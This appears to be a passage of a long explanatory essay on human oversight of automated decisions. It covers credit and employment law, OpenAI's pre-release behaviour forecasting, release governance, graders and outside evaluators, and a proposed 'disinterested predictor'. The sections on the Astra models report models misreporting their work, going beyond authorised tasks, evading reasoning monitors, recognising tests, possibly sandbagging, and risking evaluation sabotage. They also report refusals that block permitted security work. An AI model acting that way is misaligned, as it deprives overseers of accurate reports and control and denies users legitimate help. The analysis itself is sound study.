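The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its own test in July 2025. According to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing and employment. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025)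 explains that technology does this if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Campaigners told the California Privacy Protection Agency that this would let companies escape the rules through minimal human involvement, as they said employers had done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Some wanted the rules to state that reviewers need enough time and resources. The agency refused in *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects its replies to such comments, arguing that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". Business groups had complained that nobody could review every relevant fact, and the agency assured them that reviewers need not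 look at "all" information. On the agency's reading, then, someone who spends five seconds on each case fails the test, but the rules set no minimum time.

### The loan officer under each test

The officer who sees only a score probably fails all of these tests, but the consequences differ.

| Test | Does her review count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | No, because she considers no relevant data except the score | The bank needs one of the three exceptions |
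| Amsterdam appeal rulings | Almost certainly not, and the bank would have to prove otherwise | The bank needs an exception and must explain the logic to the applicant |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, because the decision rests entirely on profiling | The decision is usually lawful if the applicant can respond and contest it |
| California's privacy rules | No, because she analyses no other relevant information | The business owes the applicant notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

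The California row is partly hypothetical. The state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial-privacy law already covers, so these rules don't apply to most bank lending. They matter more to tenants and job applicants when a decision about them depends on a score.

For each test in the table, the officer's lack of access to the applicant's file matters more than the 99% rate of agreement with the score. Suppose a colleague has the applicant's bank statements, employment history and own explanation, spends ten minutes on each case, and also agrees with the score 99% of the time because the score is very good. She probably passes every test in the table, but a regulator who looked only at agreement rates could not distinguish her from the first officer.

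The test in the SCHUFA case depends on how often a low score leads to refusal, which the overall rate of agreement between officer and score doesn't show. Suppose a loan officer handles 1,000 applications, 900 with a score above the bank's cut-off and 100 below it, and follows the score in all but ten cases, or 99% of the time. If all ten exceptions are loans to low scorers, a low score leads to refusal in 90% of cases, and the bank could dispute that this is "almost all". If all ten are refusals of high scorers, every low scorer is refused.

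Even the refusal rate for low scorers doesn't show whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The careful colleague may refuse nearly all of them because the applicants' bank statements are alarming, and would have refused them without a score. A randomized trial like Dane County's could show whether the colleague relies on the score or only agrees with it.

Another problem with most of these tests is that an applicant has fewer rights when the reviewer passes. Someone refused by the careful colleague has had a better hearing than someone refused by the hurried officer, but she can't demand human intervention under Article 22, and the business owes her no notice or opt-out under California's rules. She may still have a claim to an explanation from the credit agency if the bank draws strongly on its score. Companies therefore have a reason to provide only enough human involvement to fall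 outside the rules, and Uber's two reviewers may have been an attempt to do that.

The EDPS proposes "a presumption of automation by default", though not as a legal interpretation. Under it, an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and arrange effective oversight. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether a suspect went to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. If lawmakers adopted such a presumption, companies would gain little by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

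### What the AI Act will require of overseers

Lenders can't avoid the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act by adding a human, because the duties apply to the system whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

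- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system. A bank would have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

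For the officer who sees only a score, this would be an improvement. For example, someone would have to tell her what the score leaves out, so she wouldn't assume it already reflects an applicant's new job. But Article 14 mostly covers what the overseer must be able to do. It doesn't set how often she should check a score, or require the bank to give her any evidence besides the output. A bank could teach her about automation bias, give her an override button, and find that she still follows the score in 99% of cases. Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and even experienced radiologists followed bad suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

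These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU delayed them. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the amendments in May, and Parliament voted on them in June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The amendments became law on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

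### California's law on firing by software

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that takes a different approach from the state's privacy rules. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it the No Robo Bosses Act. The governor had vetoed a predecessor in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from McNerney's office, claims that it would be the first such law in the United States.

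The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, defines an automated decision system as one that assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer can't get out of the law simply by having a manager sign the dismissal. Its duties depend on how far the employer relies on the system:

- An employer may not rely solely on the system to discipline or fire someone.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
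- If the human can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in writing when it informs her of the decision. The notice must state that a human corroborated the output and name a contact who can tell her more. She can then request a meaningful description of the data about her that the system used.

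Suppose a warehouse manager sees only a productivity score and fires anyone who falls below a cut-off. Under this law, she would have to find evidence that supports the score, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or an interview with a witness. This requirement is more concrete than "meaningful involvement". The hotline staff in Allegheny County similarly had records they could compare with the score.

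The law also lets the reviewer confirm the output using the same data that produced it. If a scanner recorded only half of an employee's parcels, the score and the scanner log will agree, but both will be wrong. Only evidence from another source would reveal the mistake.

The law also doesn't define "primarily", but this matters less because the employer bears the burden of proof in proceedings about these duties. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company unless it fires many people this way. Employers covered by a collective agreement are exempt if the agreement explicitly waives the law and gives workers other protection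 from management by algorithm.

The duties start on 1 July 2027. They protect employees, so they may not cover people like the drivers in the Amsterdam cases, whom ride-hailing companies usually treat as independent contractors.

### Green's objection to human oversight

All these laws assume that a properly equipped person will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. Some banned or restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials remain free to override the software, and some required meaningful human input.

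Green makes two criticisms of these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow incorrect software recommendations and override correct ones, and explanations don't reliably help them do better. Second, the policies make flawed tools acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy or fairness by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human, even though the agency and the vendor chose the tool.

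The *Loomis* case fits the second criticism well. It is hard to imagine the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowing sentences to draw on a secret tool that nobody had validated in the state if there were no judge to read the warnings and use her discretion.

The first criticism is probably too broad. The bail studies mostly support it, but the Allegheny hotline is a counterexample. Green could reply that few policies require the time, records and authority that the hotline staff had, and that an agency rarely knows whether its own staff are more like the hotline staff or the judges.

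He proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. If its plan relied on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can perform that oversight. Second, the public, or a body accountable to it, would review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

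This would put the burden on the people who buy the software, much as Wood and Rebera's default against opaque systems does, but someone outside the agency would check their reasons. To satisfy Green, an agency would have to test its staff, for example by mixing wrong scores into a trial and counting how many they noticed. Saying that staff are free to override a score would not be enough.

However, good evidence is slow to produce, and Dane County waited about seven years for its trial's final results. During a wait that long, an agency would keep using unaided human judgement, which nobody has approved by the same standard. Green's proposal is also about governments. A bank has no voters, so a financial regulator would have to take the public's place, and the regulator might know less about the software than the bank does.

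### The case for keeping a right to review

Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who review every case, or the cases the software sends them. A right to human review is different because the person affected decides whether to ask for it, and she often knows something relevant. OQ, for example, believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong.

This can turn a harmful reviewer into a useful one. The reviewer in the bail example corrects 40% of a tool's errors and reverses 5% of its correct outputs. If she reviewed 1,000 refusals, of which a bank's software had got 900 right, she would do slightly more harm than good. (In reality, the bank couldn't be sure of that figure because of the selective labels problem.) If only 100 of the applicants ask for a review, and 40 of them were wrongly refused, she corrects 16 refusals and wrongly reverses three. By the earlier formula, she could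 reverse up to 27% of the correct refusals in this group before doing more harm than good, compared with 4.4% when she reviews all 1,000.

The improvement comes entirely from errors being more common among people who ask for a review. If confident or well-connected people ask regardless of whether the software was wrong about them, the group will contain no more errors than usual and the improvement disappears. Asking also does not help if the reviewer sees only the score. The officer in this section's example could listen to OQ's complaint about her data and have no way to check it.

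In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one. If the aim is only to reduce errors, he may be right, particularly as software improves. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), defend a right to challenge automated decisions, partly because it respects people's dignity and autonomy. Even a perfectly calibrated score would treat an applicant as a member of a group, and she might reasonably want someone to hear why she differs from the rest of that group. She might also want to dispute the bank's cut-off, even if the score is accurate.

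A right to review and Green's proposal address different failures. In the example, 60 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants never asked for a review, perhaps because they didn't know they could or because they assumed the score was right. Green's prior checks might have found the flaw that affected them before the bank refused anyone. But the bank could not have learned from any prior check of the software that OQ disputed her data.

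## Forecasts of model behaviour and the decision to release an AI model

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. AI companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a new model, inside the company or to the public, because they don't yet know how it will behave with real users. Much of their evidence comes from prompts that staff wrote or selected to provoke bad behaviour. These prompts can show that a model is capable of a bad reply, but they are a poor guide to how often users will get one.

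In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a method for forecasting how often a model will behave in a given way. The people who use these forecasts have advantages over a bail judge. They can take more than a minute to decide, run more tests, and try the model on a few users first. But they also work for the company that sells the model.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which the company calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

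1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a new reply.
3. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. Another AI model, the grader, checks the replies for each behaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
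5. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the same grader checks a sample of real replies, and researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for a hotel's phone number, and the old model looked it up. In the simulation, the candidate model gets the same request. If its reply contains an invented number or describes a search it didn't run, the grader should flag the reply.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to improve its models with their data. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the models' use inside other companies' software, so its main forecasts describe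 ordinary chat.

Models can often tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result, which is one reason to use real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It labelled nearly all the traditional tests correctly, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

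The method is harder to apply to agents, which run commands and change files. If an unreleased agent worked on live systems during the simulation, it could do the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier sessions. In about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, a model eventually distinguished real sessions from imitations no better than chance.

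### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour for GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about tools. Across the releases it studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so about half the forecasts were closer than that and half were further off. OpenAI warns that the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger", which could mean a tenfold error or ten times the median one. Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the range, in flagged replies per 100,000:

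| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive: lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The least accurate forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become less common, but it became more common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of three.

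Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat that simple assumption, but overall they didn't. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would produce. They did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, where accuracy mattered more, and were closer for eight of them. They also beat OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Over three releases, the rates of prohibited content rose or fell by at least half in 13 instances. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of them, and the existing tests in seven.

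OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The researchers therefore couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit the outcome, but a committee deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

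Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the simulated software and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect imitation of the service would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, so later forecasts may be better. A new model that changes what people use ChatGPT for would be a harder problem, because old conversations would no longer resemble new ones.

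### A forecast of 10 and a limit of 20

Suppose OpenAI's simulation forecasts that a model will give a certain kind of bad reply 10 times per 100,000, and the company has decided not to release a model with a rate above 20. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the median error, the true rate is between 6.7 and 15, which is under the limit, but a tenfold error means it could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

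The limit is twice the forecast, so the model in the example will exceed it if the true rate is more than double the forecast. This happened with five of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, which suggests about a one in four chance of exceeding the limit. All the forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two underestimated bad behaviour, so a committee that expected errors to be equally common in both directions would have underestimated the risk. However, 20 behaviours from one release are limited evidence.

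A cautious company could demand a wider margin. To stay under 20 even after an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, a model would need a forecast below 1. None of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was that low, so a company that applied this rule to every behaviour would not have released it. The right margin depends on how bad it is to release a harmful model compared with holding back a harmless one, the same comparison that determines a bail judge's threshold.

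The limit also needs a reason. The 20 behaviours include claiming to have had experiences in the real world and producing sexual content about minors. Twenty replies per 100,000 might be tolerable for the first, but hardly anybody would accept that rate for the second.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a service handles 100 million messages a day, a behaviour at that rate occurs 500 times a day.

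Someone has to decide how much weight to give harms that are too rare for the simulation to detect. Suppose one failure occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies and does one unit of harm each time, while another occurs once in 10 million replies but does 10,000 units. The average harm per reply is 0.0002 units from the first and 0.001 from the second, so the failure that the simulation can't detect does five times as much harm. OpenAI therefore treats the method as an addition to adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model fail. Those tests can show that a disaster is possible but give little idea of how often it would happen, so a figure like 1 in 10 million would probably be someone's guess.

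The last choice is whether to delay the release. If the model already in use produces 30 bad replies per 100,000 and the candidate is forecast to produce 10, delaying probably leaves users worse off for now. The company could also try the candidate on a small group, if it is willing to give those users the bad replies. A million replies would include about 100 bad ones if the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and about 200 if it is 20, so the company could easily tell the two rates apart.

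### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

OpenAI divides a model's development into research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

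The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, assigned the roles more exactly. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, the chief executive or a person he designated made the decision and could accept any remaining risk, and the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar arrangement in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and a trust that elects some of the directors before acting. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously. Both companies have since revised their procedures.

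These arrangements make it clearer who decides than most of the systems in the earlier sections do, so a release that goes badly can be traced to the person who approved it. But tracing responsibility to that person also requires them to understand the system. A chief executive may not know that the forecast leaves out business customers, or that the worst errors tend to be underestimates, unless the advisory group tells him.

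Board members and employees can object to a release. The people who will use the model, or be harmed by someone else's use of it, have no formal say in the decision, unlike a defendant at a bail hearing, who can at least speak.

The procedures also assume that tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for whether it could do the work of an AI researcher. Anthropic therefore based its judgement on this question mainly on a survey of its own staff, according to the system card, the company's report on its tests of the model. This was reasonable, because people who work with a model every day know things about it that tests can't show once the model has reached the top of them. But the staff also own shares in the company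 and want to use the model, and outsiders can't repeat their judgement as they could repeat a test.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of the kind that produces their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in these industries. Even a weak safety case would help an investigator, because it would record why someone judged the remaining risk acceptable.

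### Restricting one Astra and shelving the next

OpenAI took two very different decisions in September 2026. The first was about GPT-6 Astra, then its most advanced model, which the company had concluded reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. As Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains, this meant that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

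OpenAI released Astra despite the "Critical" label, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The label therefore didn't determine whether OpenAI would release the model. It raised the question of who should get which abilities, which OpenAI decided itself.

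The second decision, which OpenAI announced on 28 September, was to shelve the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests Astra misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and on how it told users about its work.

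Jain also described a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also lead the agent to continue when it should have asked for permission. No forecast can determine how to weigh that usefulness against the risk.

Rai and Mint both rely on the Wall Street Journal's account, and neither specifies the standard the model failed to meet or how far short it fell. These details became important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

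Failing to mention an obstacle seems related to the fault that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. It may well be much milder, since misreporting what one has done is more serious, and OpenAI is investigating the cause. But without a published limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had changed its standard.

OpenAI did tighten other restrictions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a test with recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on a target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The company made the new model refuse more cybersecurity requests by default, and admits that it is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work. The restrictions therefore also hinder people who repair software flaws for a living.

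Shelving a model also prevents its developer from checking the forecast against public use. The fifth step of Deployment Simulation requires a release, so OpenAI can never compare a forecast for GPT-6.1 with the model's behaviour among the public. This is the selective labels problem again, with models in place of defendants. If OpenAI releases only the models with reassuring forecasts, it will find out when it was too optimistic but seldom when it was too cautious.

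### Commercial pressure

Unlike a bail judge, who earns nothing by releasing a defendant, OpenAI earns money by releasing a model, and it had strong reasons to want a release in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. OpenAI also announced that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

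In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cites 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No court has ruled on these allegations.

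OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 even though it had planned the release and had strong commercial reasons to want it, which is evidence against the simplest version of this charge. A cynic could reply that a faulty agent would have embarrassed OpenAI in front of its customers, so its interests happened to match the public's. Nobody can tell from one case whether the company would have made the same decision if those interests had conflicted, and the harder cases are those in which the faults would hurt people who aren't customers.

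Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection applies even if OpenAI decided well, because a company that can choose not to release a dangerous model can also choose to release one, and the public has no more say in one case than in the other.

Without a public regulator that has that power, OpenAI could publish its limits in advance. It has already registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. According to Williams and colleagues, it registered the forecasts and how to score them, but no rate above which it would have withdrawn the model. They suggest that companies publish forecasts and later results in system cards. If OpenAI published the limit beside each forecast, it could still release a model that exceeded a limit, but it would have to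 do so openly.

### Models that grade models

No human could read hundreds of thousands of replies for each release, so AI models do most of the checking. In the GPT-5.4 study, GPT-5 graded the replies. In the experiments with coding agents, GPT-5.4 imitated the tools and rated how realistic the imitation was. People wrote the grader's instructions and checked its accuracy beforehand, but they did not see most of the replies.

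Small grading errors matter a great deal when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and a grader that is right 99.99% of the time catches them all but also wrongly flags about 10 good replies. The measured rate is then 20 in 100,000, double the true rate.

Comparing the forecast with the outcome wouldn't reveal this, because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. Both rates would be 20, and the forecast would look perfect. The same is true of a grader that misses half of all lies. The errors in the table above therefore measure only how well the simulation predicts the grader's later verdicts. Only people who check samples by hand can find out how well those verdicts match a careful person's.

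A model used as a grader may also favour models related to it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models by four companies, and they acknowledge that it might have been "marking its own homework". A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. A comparison with Petri, a testing tool by Anthropic, is more reassuring. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which placed 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

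Graders that look for deception often rely on the candidate model's written reasoning, where it may state that it is about to cut a corner. This works only as long as models write down what they are doing. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that the new Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. thezvi suspects that it may even have deliberately underperformed in tests of biological knowledge. This is speculation, though an outside assessor did find large improvements in an area where OpenAI's own tests found few.

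GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. According to the system card, such a model working on the company's research could alter the code or results of an evaluation, or mislead researchers about an experiment, and the changes might look like ordinary work. The people deciding on the next release would then be relying on forecasts that a previous model had helped to distort. Infobae reports that before expanding the model's internal use, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and built a central system, called Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

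### Outside evaluators

If neither the company nor its models are neutral, an obvious remedy is to let outsiders check. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose roles ITPro describes. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

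The conditions on an outside evaluator's work matter as much as its access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish claims that rest on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so.

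That last provision is good because readers will at least know that something is missing. Still, thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators' role is also limited to investigating and reporting. They can embarrass OpenAI after a bad release, or perhaps before one, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Green's proposal, by contrast, would give outsiders a veto.

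Outsiders without an agreement with the developer could run their own simulation on public conversations. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Although the WildChat conversations were two or three years old, they also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

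Forecasting from public data is least reliable for the behaviours that made the Astra decisions hardest. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this kind, and public data from 2023 are unlikely to show them because people weren't then asking ChatGPT to run long projects. An auditor also needs the candidate model, which only the company can provide before a release. Public data are therefore most useful for checking a decision after it has been made.

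### A predictor with no stake in the answer

A more radical proposal is to change the software that makes the predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train a system that estimates what is true and has no preference about what happens next. They think current models acquire goals from their training, partly by imitating people, who have goals, and partly because developers reward replies that people like. Such a model might skew its predictions to bring about the outcome it prefers.

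Their design tries to prevent this in two ways. First, it separates what people say from what is true. If someone wrote on a forum that a drug is harmless, the training data record only that this person wrote it. "The drug is harmless" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Second, developers train the predictor only to fit a fixed set of data. They never reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its answers, though it can still predict those effects.

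People then decide on a harm to prevent and set a limit. Before the system gives an answer, the predictor estimates the chance of that harm if it answers and if it stays silent. A guardrail, a simple rule outside the predictor, withholds the answer if the difference reaches the limit. The difference is in log-odds:

increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if it answers) − ln(odds of harm if it stays silent)

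Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system doesn't answer and 2 in 1,000 if it does. Answering roughly doubles the odds of harm, which raises their natural logarithm by about 0.69. A guardrail that limits this increase to 0.5 withholds the answer, and one that limits it to 1 allows the answer, but either way no human reviews the decision.

The choice of scale is a value judgement. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million is the same increase (0.69) as a rise from 1 in a thousand to 2 in a thousand, though the answer adds only a thousandth as much risk. Someone who cares about the number of people harmed would want to treat the two cases differently. The design also sets a minimum probability, below which such differences disappear.

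Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each increase the log-odds of harm by 0.05, none comes near a limit of 0.5. But if the increases add, the total is 5, and the odds of harm are about 150 times as high. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for everything the system does over time. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within this second limit.

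Their main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident, meaning one that would exceed this second limit even behind the guardrail. They compare predictors that fit the data about equally well. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

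The result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000.

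That number is only an illustration and deserves little weight. A predictor might make all 10,000 mistakes for one reason, such as a false belief that it is harmless for lonely users to grow attached to a chatbot. If 1% of predictors held that belief, R would be about 1%. The theorem allows for this because it doesn't assume independence, but it is reassuring only if R is measured and found to be small. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can calculate R or C directly. The case for a small C is somewhat better, because if developers never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, training gives no direct advantage to the dangerous ones.

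The paper also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data, people who misuse a sound predictor, or agents that others build on top of one. It states requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but provides no finished method. Because it offers only a design and an argument for it, nobody can yet compare the design's record with that of Deployment Simulation.

The timing of people's decisions matters for human responsibility. The guardrail's designers are more like the Dane County officials who chose the recommendations than the commissioner who saw the defendant. Commanders who set limits before activating an autonomous weapon are in a similar position. These people can take their time, consult others and explain their choice in public, which the judge with forty seconds can't do. But nobody looks at the individual case, so if the designers define the harm badly, their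 mistake affects every answer the guardrail checks.

The design also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug during an emergency, and the guardrail withholds it because someone could use the information to poison a person. The patient may die because of a limit that people set months earlier to stop poisoners. Bengio and colleagues recognise that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis. A hospital might partly address the problem by having someone on duty who could overrule the guardrail, provided that person had the time and information to judge the request.

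A disinterested predictor could also help with release decisions. If it worked, OpenAI could use it to estimate how often a candidate model would lie to users, without worrying that the estimate was biased in favour of a related model. The company would still choose the limit of 20 and decide whether to delay the release, and it would still have a commercial incentive to go ahead.

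## Software that recommends military targets

Armed forces use predictive systems to suggest people and places to attack, and say that a commander makes the decision. These systems formally support decisions, as bail scores do, but nobody can appeal against an air strike, and the people it kills usually don't know that anyone is considering it. The evidence about these systems is also much weaker than the evidence about those used by courts or hotlines, because armies keep their records secret and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials.

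### From surveillance to a list

An army with drones, satellites and phone intercepts collects far more than its analysts can look at. Target-recommendation software reduces this material to a list, roughly as follows:

1. It attaches each item, such as a video frame or a phone call, to a place on a map or a person's file.
2. It looks for patterns that resemble known targets. In video, that means shapes such as vehicles. For people, it means habits and contacts like those of known fighters.
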